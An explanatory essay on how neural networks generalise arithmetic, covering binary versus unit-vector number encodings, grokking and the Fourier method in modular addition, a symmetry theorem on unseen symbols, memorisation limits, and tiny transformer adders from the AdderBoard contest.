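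Much of this argument was about whether such networks are good models of the mind. In *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, Hadley (2001) objects that people don't learn these patterns from the few examples they are shown. They complete "A blicket is a ..." within seconds of reading "A rose is a rose", too quickly for new connections in the brain to form, so they must be using skills they already have. The made-up word also consists of familiar letters and sounds. This is a fair objection to comparing people with a network that starts from random weights, but it doesn't affect the result for arithmetic. Marcus and Elman agree that a network doesn't learn to use an input that was unused in training, and in arithmetic the digit missing from training is usually the one that makes a number larger.

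### Comparing 8 with 7

Comparing two numbers shows how this limits generalisation to larger numbers. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it receives the digits of two four-digit binary numbers, a and b, with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 for a and −8, −4, −2 and −1 for b. Its weighted sum is then a − b, so for any two numbers from 0 to 15 it outputs 1 only when a is larger than b.

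Now train the unit only on numbers from 0 to 7. The digit worth 8 is always 0, so its two weights keep their starting values, say 0.1 for a and −0.1 for b. Suppose training finds the correct weights for the other digits. When a is 8 (1000) and b is 7 (0111), the sum is

0.1 − 4 − 2 − 1 = −6.9

and the unit ranks 7 above 8. In effect, it compares 000 with 111.

The unit correctly ranks any two numbers from 8 to 15. For 12 and 9, for example, the starting values cancel and the remaining digits give 4 − 1 = 3, so it ranks 12 higher. It fails on some pairs when only one of the numbers is above 7. Of the 64 such pairs with a as the larger number, it gets 28 right and 28 wrong. In the other 8, such as 15 and 7, the result depends on the sign of a random starting weight.

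Adding one large number to the training set may not be enough. Comparing 15 with 0 already gives a sum of 7.1, so that example produces little or no error and hardly changes the weight. Comparing 8 with 7 is far more useful, because the unit's answer is correct only if that weight exceeds 7.

Addition has the same weakness. If a network has learned to add numbers from 0 to 7 and its weights for the digit worth 8 are still close to 0, it treats 8 + 1 as 0 + 1 and returns about 1.

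### Adding numbers held out at random

When training includes both values of every digit, binary encoding can work very well on new numbers. In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer-based network to add eight-digit binary numbers (0 to 255). They gave each digit position its own learned vector and represented a number by adding the vectors for its 1s. For example, the code for 1001 is the sum of the vectors for the eights and ones digits.

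When all 256 numbers appeared in training, the network got every unseen pair right. Yan and colleagues then removed random numbers from training and tested the network on them.

| Numbers in training | Share of the range | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (unseen pairs only) | 100% | 100% |
| 224 | 87.5% | 100% |
| 192 | 75% | 100% |
| 128 | 50% | 100% |
| 89 | 35% | 100% |
| 76 | 30% | 99.00% |
| 64 | 25% | 96.53% |

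Sixty-four numbers form only 4,096 of the 65,536 possible ordered pairs, so this is strong evidence of generalisation to unseen numbers. Binary digits represent the 192 missing numbers using the same eight vectors as the numbers in training, whereas unit vectors would have given each missing number its own untrained input unit.

The random choice of training numbers matters a great deal. Each digit is 1 in half of the numbers from 0 to 255, so 64 randomly chosen numbers almost certainly include both values of every digit. The numbers from 0 to 127 would make a training set of 128, the same size as one with perfect accuracy in the table, but the digit worth 128 would always be 0. The results therefore don't test magnitude generalisation.

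Yan and colleagues also plotted the learned codes and found that the held-out numbers fell in their logical places among the others. Each code is a sum of eight vectors, so once the network has learned those vectors from other numbers, the position of a held-out number follows automatically. The accuracy on held-out sums is better evidence than the plot, because the rest of the network had to use those codes correctly.

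Binary digits helped only in some forms. Yan and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to sort lists of up to eight numbers and tested them on lists of eight, many containing close values such as 53 and 54. With unit vectors, a transformer put 93.11% of the numbers in the right place. The score rose to 96.67% with binary digits and a learned vector for each digit, but fell to 77.11% with the raw digits alone.

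### Periodic signals beyond the trained range

Binary inputs can even help with numbers larger than any in training, provided that those numbers need no new digit. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (December 2025) tests this with Normalized Base-2 Encoding, which scales every number to between 0 and 1 and writes it in binary:

x = B₁/2 + B₂/4 + B₃/8 + ...

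The number 0.75 becomes 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. A plain network with five hidden layers of 512 units was trained on about 7,000 points below 0.7 from a sine, triangle, sawtooth or square wave, then tested on the range from 0.7 to 1. For comparison, other networks received the input x as a single value or as a Fourier encoding, made up of sines and cosines of x at frequencies 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The results depend on how many cycles the signal completes between 0 and 1. With 24 cycles, both binary and Fourier inputs let the network continue all four waves, and Fourier inputs were slightly more accurate. With about 22.6 cycles, Fourier inputs failed on every wave, while binary inputs still worked. However, the binary network's error on the triangle wave ranged from 0.03 to 0.50 depending on the random start (always predicting the mean would give an error of 1). With 17 cycles, both did much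 worse. Networks that received x as a single value could not fit the signals even inside the trained range.

Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Every test point between 0.7 and 1 has a partner 0.5 below it, which lies in the trained range and has the same binary digits except for the first. If the signal has 24 cycles, a shift of 0.5 covers 12 of them, so both points have the same value and the network can ignore the first digit. With 17 cycles, the shift covers 8½, which reverses the sign of a sine wave. The network then has to learn how the first digit changes the answer, and only the training points between 0.5 and 0.7 show this. With 22.6 cycles, the shift covers 11.3, which isn't a whole number either, so this argument doesn't explain why binary inputs still worked there.

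The first version of the study proposed that the network learns how digit patterns relate to phase (position within a cycle), and that this relation carries over to new positions. In a network trained on a sine wave, the activations of the hidden units formed clusters that corresponded to phases, and each cluster had its own pattern in digits 5, 6 and 7. Points above 0.7 fell into the right clusters although the network had never seen them. A revised version withdraws the explanation and proposes no mechanism. It also corrects an earlier conclusion that Fourier inputs cannot extend the signals at all.

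Marcus's result implies that training must extend beyond 0.5, because the first digit is 0 for every number below that. The study recommends going to at least 0.7. If training stopped at 0.5, the weights for the first digit would receive no gradient from the data, and the study's penalty on large weights would pull them towards 0, so the network would treat 0.6 much like 0.1. In whole numbers, a network with ten binary digits trained on 0 to 700 might continue a pattern up to 1,023, but 1,024 needs an eleventh digit. Widening the scale doesn't remove this limit, because the largest training number must still exceed half the scale. The revised version also limits its findings to one network design and to artificial, exactly periodic signals, so success on real data remains uncertain.

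### Inside a small eight-bit adder

A neural network can add binary numbers correctly without using column addition. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, a blog post, examines a network with three layers of 12, 10 and 8 units and 422 weights and biases. It receives two eight-digit numbers, with −1 for each 0 and +1 for each 1, and returns the last eight digits of their sum. The blogger expected to find something like logic gates in a computer chip, adding each pair of digits and passing a carry to the next. For 11111111 + 00000001, a carry has to travel through all eight columns, which seemed to require about eight layers.

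The trained network had three layers and no carry circuit. In the first layer, the weights roughly doubled from each digit to the next, and matching digits of the two operands mostly had the same weight. A unit with such weights calculates the whole sum as a single value. For 3 + 6, written as 0011 and 0110, it adds 2 + 1 and 4 + 2 to get 9. Coding the digits as −1 and +1 only changes the scale and adds a constant, which the bias can cancel.

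The network must then turn that value back into binary digits. As the sum increases by 1 at a time, its last digit alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the next runs 0, 0, 1, 1, and each further digit repeats half as often. Each digit of the answer is therefore a square wave in the value of the sum. The first-layer units produced smooth waves with periods such as 4, 8 and 32, and the later layers combined these and sharpened them towards −1 and +1. The twos digit repeats every 4 numbers, so it is 0 for 9, which is one more than a multiple of 4. The network needs no separate step to carry from 1 + 1, because the value of the sum already includes the carry.

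The activation function probably encouraged this solution. The blogger had designed the first layer's function for logic tasks, and its graph looks like a single cycle of a flattened sine wave. Training with an actual sine gave much the same result. The blogger also repeatedly rounded weights to nearby simple values during training to make the pattern easier to see. Networks this small reached a perfect solution only from some random starting weights.

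The training sums were random pairs from the whole eight-digit range, so perfect accuracy shows that training can find a compact method but doesn't show that the method extends to new digits. Training still has to find each of the doubling weights separately. If both operands had stayed below 128, the top digit of each would always have been −1. The weights on those digits would have received a gradient, but only as part of a constant, and nothing in the data would have made them twice as large as the weights next to them.

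## A number as a unit vector: modular addition and the number never seen

Binary digits let a new number reuse weights trained on other numbers, but unit vectors don't, because each number has its own input weights. Networks can still learn arithmetic from unit vectors very well if every number appears somewhere in training. The best-studied case is modular addition.

### Filling in the table

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. When a sum reaches the modulus, you subtract the modulus, so with modulus 97, 50 + 60 gives 110 − 97 = 13. There are only 97 numbers, so the whole operation fits into a table of 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries.

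Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of such tables and tested them on the rest, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku. Each number was a separate token, so the network received no information about its digits or size. Some operations that look different to people are therefore the same task for the network. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 are renamed 1, 2, 4 and 3, the addition table for modulus 4 becomes the multiplication table for modulus 5 (without 0), so 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 3. Addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 match in the same way.

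The best-known run by Power and colleagues used division modulo 97, with half the table in training. The network got almost every training example right within 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the held-out examples before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get them right too. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking". Generalisation took longer with smaller training sets. On a table of permutations, with about 25–30% of the entries in training, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Addition and other operations where the order of the operands doesn't matter tended to need less data than closely related operations such as subtraction. On one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table in training.

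Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830 sums, and every step used all of it, so each step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data). The network had memorised the training sums by about epoch 1,400 and reached nearly 100% accuracy on the others after around 10,000 epochs. The outcome depended on how much of the table was used for training.

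| Modulus | Share of pairs in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10% or 20% | no generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30% to 50% | memorises first, generalises later |
| 113 | 60% or more | generalises at once |
| 401 | 5% or 10% | memorises and never generalises |
| 401 | 20% or 30% | generalises at once |

The raw number of examples does not determine whether the network succeeds. Ten per cent of the table for 401 is about 16,000 sums, more than the entire table for 113, and the network still failed.

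The share of the table used for training at which the delay appears varies with the set-up. *Exploring Grokking* (2024) found the delay most pronounced when networks trained on around 50% of the table for modulus 97. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the same table because its networks generalised without the delay when they trained on more.

### Numbers as angles

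Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the trained network adds. Each number n becomes an angle w_k n, where w_k = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is a frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers from 0 to 112 go once around a circle, and at frequency 14 they go around fourteen times. The table of learned token vectors supplies the sine and cosine of each angle. If the operands a and b have the angles θ and φ, the later layers combine them with the identities

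cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ

and give every possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where α_k is a learned weight for each frequency. A cosine is largest at angle 0, so the highest score goes to the c that equals a + b after any wrapping around.

A clock with modulus 12 is small enough to check by hand. At frequency 1 each hour is 30°, so 8 sits at 240° and 5 at 150°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.866, and their sines are −0.866 and 0.5. The identities give

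cosine of the sum = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(0.5) = 0.866

sine of the sum = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(0.5) = 0.5

which is the point at 30°, the place of the number 1. That is correct, since five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 are close behind at 0.866. A second frequency widens the gap. At frequency 5 each hour is 150°, which puts neighbouring numbers far apart. With both scores added, the answer 1 gets 2, its neighbours get 0, and the best wrong answers, 3 and 11, get only 1.

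The network with modulus 113 used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 out of 1, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. Five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except these five components from the scores, the network's error measure fell by 70%, whereas deleting any one of the five made the error much worse. Networks trained from four other random starts used different frequencies but the same method. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) found the same method with modulus 67 in a network with no attention and only 24 hidden units. They also built a version by hand that needs only five hidden units when it is given the sines and cosines.

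This method explains how a network can fill in missing pairs. It needs one angle per number and frequency, and once a number has its angles, the same formula covers every sum that contains it. But the network has to learn those angles from training sums. With 30% of the addition table modulo 113, each number appears in about 34 training sums as the first operand and about 34 as the second. The chance that a random selection leaves out any number entirely is below one in 10³⁰. Grokking in these experiments is therefore success on unseen pairs of numbers that all appeared in training.

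A LessWrong post, *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical 'naturalness'*, explains why the network's use of a circle is less odd than it may look to people, who add numbers as sizes. The network never receives a number's size, only the position of the unit that is on.

### Why the right answers come late

Much of the delay has to do with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A weight stays large only if training on the examples keeps restoring it. Memorising 3,830 separate sums takes more total weight than using the angles does.

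Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by deleting the five frequencies from the network's scores at different points in training and measuring how much worse its answers to the training sums became. At epoch 1,400 the deletion did little harm, so the network was relying on memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 epochs the deletion did more and more harm, although ordinary accuracy barely moved. The angle method was growing alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on the held-out sums rose suddenly only between about 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still gives this account and adds an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising and a generalising mechanism compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one.

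Without weight decay or some other restraint, the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not generalise. The famous division run had no weight decay, however, so networks must be able to generalise without it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that sudden instabilities in training can have a similar effect to weight decay. Architecture also matters, since the network that Pearce and colleagues studied generalised only after they split at least one of its weight matrices into a product of two.

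In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a reason why the network doesn't find the angles immediately. Early in training, a network behaves roughly like a learner that compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. They prove that in this phase no learner that treats the symbols as interchangeable can do well on modular addition unless it sees a constant fraction of all pairs. Networks that have left this phase can do well with substantially fewer pairs.

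The encoding also affects the delay. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 113 with several encodings. With unit vectors, the networks generalised late and suddenly. With binary digits, or sines and cosines of the number, generalisation improved steadily from early on. Part of the delay is presumably the time the network needs to turn arbitrary symbols into a useful code, since sines and cosines already contain the angles. Binary digits removed the sudden jump for addition but not for multiplication.

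### The swap theorem

A network can't learn an angle for a number that never appears in training. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021) proved a theorem about this kind of failure in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*. In their example, the two-letter words AA, GG, LL and MM are good, while AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people conclude at once that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z appeared in the examples.

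Let D be the training set, w a test input and L(D, w) the output for w after training on D. Let τ be a transformation of the inputs, here one that exchanges Y and Z whenever either is the second letter. τ(D) is the training set with every input transformed and every answer left as it was. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. τ(D) = D, so the transformation leaves the training set unchanged.
2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so transforming the training set and the test input together leaves the output unchanged.

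It follows that the network gives w and τ(w) the same output. The proof takes three lines:

L(D, τ(w))

= L(τ(D), τ(w)), by the first assumption

= L(D, w), by the second.

The first assumption holds here because no training word contains Y or Z. If w is YY, then τ(w) is YZ. The network gives both words the same rating, so at least one rating is wrong.

The second assumption concerns the learner. With unit vectors, it is easiest to picture two networks whose starting weights are identical, except that the weights leaving the unit for Y and the unit for Z have changed places. Random initialisation makes the two starts equally likely. Neither unit is ever on in training, so the rest of the two networks develops identically, and the first network's output for YY is the second network's output for YZ. This argument needs four conditions:

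- The input enters the network only through weighted sums, as in any ordinary first layer.
- The starting weights of the two units come from the same distribution, for example independent draws from one bell curve.
- Any penalty on large weights treats the two units alike. Penalties on the squares or on the absolute values of the weights both do.
- The training rule treats them alike. Gradient descent does, and so does Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight. The choice of examples at each step must not depend on the current weights.

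Because the starting weights are random, "the same output" means the same distribution of outputs over many random starts. One trained network may well give YY a higher score than YZ, but an equally likely start produces the opposite ranking. The conditions don't involve the number of layers or the amount of data, so more of either doesn't help as long as Y and Z stay out of training.

### Experiments with three codes

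Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested this with networks of one to three hidden layers. They trained the networks on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 mismatched ones, then tested them on words that included YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY. They repeated each experiment 40 times with three codes for the letters.

| Code for a letter | Overlap with other letters | Ratings for unseen letters |
|---|---|---|
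| Unit vector | none | no discernible pattern |
| Random vectors at right angles to each other | none, though each letter uses many units | no discernible pattern |
| Three of 26 units on, chosen at random | some | YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY |

The middle row shows that unused input units don't fully explain the failure. With these random vectors, practically every input unit is active in every training word, so all the first-layer weights receive gradients. But the code for Y is at right angles to every code in the training set, and gradient descent changes the first layer's response only along directions present in the training inputs. The theorem covers this case for gradient descent with a penalty on squared weights, but not for Adam. It doesn't cover the three-unit codes, where the networks generalised partly but far from perfectly.

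A second experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. One network turned each image into ten probabilities, one per digit, and a second network used these to classify whether the two digits matched. The second network was trained on 0 to 7 and tested on 8 and 9. It did better on the new digits when the image network had trained for one epoch than when it had trained for twelve, because a poorly trained image network gives an 8 some activity on the units for other digits, while a well-trained one produces nearly pure unit vectors.

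### 5 + 100 and 5 + 101

Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested matching, not arithmetic, so the following result is derived from their theorem rather than from an experiment. Suppose a network has input units for 100 and 101, but training covers only sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Swapping 100 and 101 wherever they appear as operands leaves every training sum unchanged, so under the conditions above, the network gives 5 + 100 and 5 + 101 the same distribution of answers over random starts.

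This limits accuracy. If the network returns 105 for 5 + 100 in some share of runs, it returns 105 equally often for 5 + 101. The shares of runs that return 105 and 106 cannot add up to more than 100%, so average accuracy on the two sums is at most 50%. If all the numbers from 100 to 199 are missing from training, the same reasoning limits average accuracy on 5 plus one of them to 1%.

A single linear unit with one input per number for each operand starts with all weights at 0 and is trained by gradient descent until it fits every training sum. Without a bias, each number from 0 to 99 gets a weight equal to itself, but the weights for 100 and 101 stay at 0, so the unit returns 5 for both 5 + 100 and 5 + 101. With a bias, the bias absorbs part of every number's value, and the unit returns about 53.5 for both sums, as if the unseen operand were 48.5. A linear unit with scalar inputs, trained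 on the same sums, would return 105 and 106.

In the comparison task, swapping the unseen numbers 100 and 101 turns "is 100 larger than 101?" into "is 101 larger than 100?". The network answers yes to both equally often, although only the second yes is correct, so its average accuracy on the two questions is exactly 50%. The theorem doesn't determine how an unseen number ranks against seen ones, since the swap doesn't change the seen numbers. A simple linear comparison unit would probably place an unseen number near the middle. Training from small starting weights gives low numbers negative weights and high numbers positive ones, so 100, whose weight is still close to 0, ranks above 20 but below 80. The binary comparison unit, by contrast, treated an 8 as if it were 0.

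A transformer trained with weight decay would give the same answer for both missing numbers, 100 and 101, even within a single run. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, a token vector that receives no gradient shrinks by 0.1% per step. After 10,000 steps less than 0.005% of it remains, so the vectors for both numbers are practically zero.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) describes learning addition as completing a matrix of rank 2, and this makes the difference between a missing pair and a missing number easy to see. In such a table, three known sums determine a fourth:

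12 + 7 = (12 + 30) + (41 + 7) − (41 + 30) = 42 + 48 − 71 = 19

If the whole row for 100 is empty, there is no entry from which to work out the others. A single entry, such as 100 + 0 = 100, would be enough to work out the rest of the row and would break the symmetry between 100 and 101. Gradient descent might not make good use of one example, however.

### Answers that never occur in training

Networks that fill in tables usually have one output unit per possible answer. A softmax turns their scores z into probabilities,

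p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

and with the usual error measure, the slope for the score of answer c is p_c − y_c, where y_c is 1 if c is the right answer and 0 if it isn't. If c is never the right answer in training, the slope is always p_c, which is positive, so every training example pushes that score down.

Suppressing outputs that are never correct in training doesn't affect 5 + 100, because 105 occurs in training as the answer to 50 + 55. But the largest training sum is 99 + 99 = 198, so for 99 + 100 the operand 100 is new and training has also suppressed the correct output, 199. Learning the other answers doesn't help the network produce 199, because each output has its own incoming weights, as in the binary copy task.

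A network can also represent the same number differently as input and as output. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had separate tables for reading and producing numbers, so a number that appeared in training only as an answer would get angles on the output side and none on the input side.

### Relations that survive relabelling

Part of this result does not apply to transformers. Brugiapaglia and colleagues extended their theorem to recurrent networks, which read one letter at a time and use the same input weights for each, but this extension looks mistaken. With shared weights, YY produces two identical vectors and YZ produces two different ones, even if the weights for Y and Z are still at their random starting values. A network could learn to detect whether two vectors are identical. Exchanging Y and Z in only the second position can now change the network's output, and exchanging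 them in both positions turns YY into ZZ, which is also a match. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) raises the same objection to a related proof. The recurrent networks of Brugiapaglia and colleagues did fail on unseen unit vectors, but this seems to be due to how they were trained and not inevitable.

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols however much data they receive. Sufficiently wide transformers can learn tasks such as same-or-different and apply them to unseen symbols, if the training examples are numerous and varied enough. Attention compares token vectors with each other, and whether two tokens match doesn't depend on which tokens they are. In the proof for transformers, only the last layer is trained and the others keep their random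 starting values, so the result doesn't rely on learning anything about individual symbols.

This covers very little of arithmetic. A transformer could in principle learn that x − x = 0 and apply it to 100 without having seen 100. But comparisons and sums depend on which numbers the symbols stand for, so it couldn't work out whether 100 > 101, or what 5 + 100 equals, in the same way. Even x + 0 = x is difficult, because the network has to produce the unseen symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large token vectors fail to copy symbols absent from their training data, and that adding one trainable number per attention head fixes this by making it easier to pass a token's own vector on to the output.

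### Shared parts and earlier training

Defenders of neural networks can reply that real inputs are seldom pure unit vectors. The theorem does not rule out generalisation to a new number if its code shares parts with codes from training, or if other tasks have already trained that code.

Shared parts let the binary adder of Yan and colleagues handle 192 numbers it had never received, but they don't guarantee that a network will find the rule without help. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) trained plain networks to decide whether two binary vectors of 2 to 100 digits were equal. Accuracy on new pairs stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. It was still 52% when every test vector had also appeared in training, once in each position, as part of an unequal pair. Adding units that compute the absolute difference between digits in the same position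 raised accuracy to 100%. The same units raised accuracy from 75% to 100% on a test of which binary number was larger.

Training on text can give numbers useful encodings before a network learns arithmetic. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* that two common kinds of word vectors learned from ordinary text, word2vec and GloVe, accurately encode the size of numbers up to 1,000. If a network starts from such vectors, 100 and 101 are no longer interchangeable, even if neither appears in a training sum.

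The network must still learn to add with those vectors in a way that extends to numbers missing from the sums. It may fail to, as in Marcus's copy-or-invert experiment, where practice with the last digit in one task did not carry over to the other. A pre-trained encoding may also suit the task badly. In *Let Me Grok for You*, number vectors taken from a GPT model led to the same late, sudden generalisation on modular addition as plain unit vectors.

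## What a lookup table costs: ten-digit addition in a few dozen parameters

The networks that learned modular addition could use a separate input unit for every number because there were only 113 numbers. A unit vector for n-bit numbers needs 2^n units, while a binary code needs n. A full table of sums grows even faster because it has a row for every pair of operands, which makes 2^(2n) rows, each holding a sum of n + 1 bits. A table of products has the same number of rows, but each holds 2n bits.

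| Bits per number | Units in a unit vector | Units in a binary code | Table of sums | Table of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 74 kilobytes | 131 kilobytes |
| 16 | 65,536 | 16 | 9.1 gigabytes | 17.2 gigabytes |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 32 | 76 exabytes | 148 exabytes |

An exabyte is a billion gigabytes. Since a + b = b + a, a table could leave out almost half of its rows, but adding one bit to each operand quadruples the number of rows, which more than offsets that reduction.

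A lookup table of sums for two operands of up to ten decimal digits has 10^20 rows. The largest sum, 19,999,999,998, takes 35 bits, so the whole table comes to 3.5 × 10^21 bits, or about 440 exabytes.

### How much a network can memorise

Researchers measure a network's memory by training it on data that follow no rule and counting how many bits it can reproduce. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), used made-up facts and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter (any number that training can adjust, such as a weight or a bias). Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), used random data and got about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of the GPT family. Small transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter when they memorised random labels. According to *How Much Information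 Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and got 1 bit with 100 appearances.

Dividing the size of a table of sums by either of the two larger estimates gives the number of parameters a network would need to store the table.

| Digits per operand | Rows | Bits per row | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
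|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 8 | 40,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 10^6 | 11 | 5.5 million | 3.1 million |
| 4 | 10^8 | 15 | 750 million | 420 million |
| 5 | 10^10 | 18 | 90 billion | 50 billion |
| 6 | 10^12 | 21 | 10.5 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10 | 10^20 | 35 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 9.7 × 10^20 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. The largest language models of known size have one to a few trillion parameters. The table for ten-digit sums would need hundreds of millions of times more, and training would take 10^23 examples if each row appeared 1,000 times. Whichever estimate is right, a network that reliably adds random ten-digit numbers isn't looking up whole sums.

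A model with seven billion parameters could store every four-digit sum in about a ninth of its memory, so it might answer three- or four-digit sums correctly by using a lookup table. Correct answers don't show that it does, though, since ordinary text is unlikely to contain all 100 million four-digit sums.

### The table for one column

Column addition uses a far smaller table, which it reuses for every column. In binary, the table has 8 rows, one for each combination of the two operand digits and the carry. The digit to write is 1 if one or all three of these are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are.

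Each of the 200 rows in the decimal version takes 5 bits (four for the digit and one for the carry), so the table takes 1,000 bits, or 500 parameters at 2 bits each. If the network first adds the two digits and the carry, the table needs only one row for each total from 0 to 19, which makes 20 rows and 100 bits. Language models seem to hold tables of about this size for pairs of digits. But an adder must also bring the right digits together and pass on the carry, and a network trained on every column case can still fail at that.

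### AdderBoard

In early 2026 the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to each train the smallest possible transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters that got every test sum right. Codex got down to 1,644 parameters, with 99.04% accuracy, by making each pair of digits a single token. Papailiopoulos then opened the task to everyone as a contest called AdderBoard.

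The test has 10,000 random pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999, plus ten special cases with long carries or extreme values. Scoring is by exact match. The model must contain self-attention and write its answer one token at a time. The surrounding code may not pair up digits or keep track of carries. Entrants may choose the input format, including reversed digits, as long as it is fixed and doesn't reveal the answer. Parameters used in several places count once, and fixed position encodings don't count.

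The best results so far, shown below, come from two lists. In one, a training algorithm has to find the weights. In the other, people or AI tools set the weights directly, which shows only what a transformer of that size can represent.

| | Weights set by hand | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| First entries | – | 6,080 and 1,644 |
| Best on the board, April 2026 | 10 | 62 |
| Smaller models reported elsewhere | 5 (October 2026) | 57 (March 2026) |

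A model can reach the pass mark of 99% without carrying perfectly. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu considers a network that works out each digit from its own column and the two to the right, and puts its accuracy at 99.5%, which appears to be the accuracy per digit. The network goes wrong when a carry has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9. This happens in about 3.6% of random ten-digit sums, so the network would get only about 96.4% of whole answers right and fail the test. Looking one column further would raise this to about 99.7%, which passes, though 9999999999 + 1 would still come out wrong. The leading entries in both lists scored 100%, so they didn't depend on the 1% of errors the test allows.

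### An adder with five parameters

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes the smallest hand-set adder. An AI agent designed it from the contest rules in eight minutes, for $1.05. The adder has a single layer with two attention heads, units that each carry out their own attention step. It got all 10,010 sums right in each of three test sets.

**Aligning the digits.** The input lists the digits of the first operand from the ones upwards, then a 0, then the second operand in the same way and another 0. Each operand and its 0 take up 11 places, so matching digits of the two operands are 11 places apart, and each digit of the answer comes 11 places after the matching digit of the second operand. The position encoding is a wave that repeats every 11 places, so digits in the same column have the same position code and an attention head can attend to both operands' digits at once. One parameter,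 set at 60, makes the attention so sharp that other columns get almost no weight.

**Adding a column.** The first head averages the two digits in the column that the model is about to answer, and a gain of 2 turns the average into their sum. The model then puts this sum on a circle with ten positions, 36° apart, and gives each possible answer digit k the score

score(k) = cos(36° × (a + b + carry − k))

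Nanda and colleagues found this method in their modular-addition network. Here it uses modulus 10 and a single frequency, so a total of 16 gives the highest score to the digit 6.

**Passing the carry.** The second head looks one column back, where the answer digit is already written. Let s be the sum of the two operand digits there and o the answer digit. If c is the carry that came into that column and c′ the carry that leaves it, then s + c = o + 10c′, and so

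s − o = 10c′ − c

The difference is 10 or 9 if there is a carry to pass on, and 0 or −1 if there isn't. The head averages over three tokens, so its output is a third of this difference, which a steep sigmoid with its threshold at 1.5 turns into 1 or 0. The model doesn't need to store carries, because it can recover each one from the digit it has just written.

The sum 289 + 173 from the introduction produces all four differences.

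| Column | Sum of the two digits | s − o, one column back | Carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tens | 15 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3 | 15 − 6 = 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Thousands | 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, by an entrant called alexlitz, explains a 36-parameter hand-set adder that works quite differently. It reads and writes numbers in the ordinary order. Its attention weights fall by a factor of ten from one place to the next, so the model adds up the whole sum as a single value. It then subtracts the digits it has already written and picks the largest digit that still fits into what is left. Like the small eight-bit adder, it needs no separate carries. However, it has to run in 64-bit arithmetic, because a sum of 11 digits is too long for the usual 32-bit format.

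### Why the trained adders are larger

Training a model, unlike setting its weights by hand, requires a path from random weights to the solution with a useful error slope along the way. The five-parameter adder provides almost no such slope. Its sigmoid is so steep that, for the differences that actually occur, the carry's slope with respect to the threshold is less than one ten-billionth, so gradient descent could neither find that threshold nor correct it. According to alexlitz, a transformer probably couldn't learn the 36-parameter design either, because the very large scores would make training unstable and almost nobody trains in 64-bit arithmetic. Liu estimates that about ten parameters should be enough for an adder built from convolutions, but needed 181 in practice, because training has trouble finding weights in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100 and some ReLU units may get stuck at 0.

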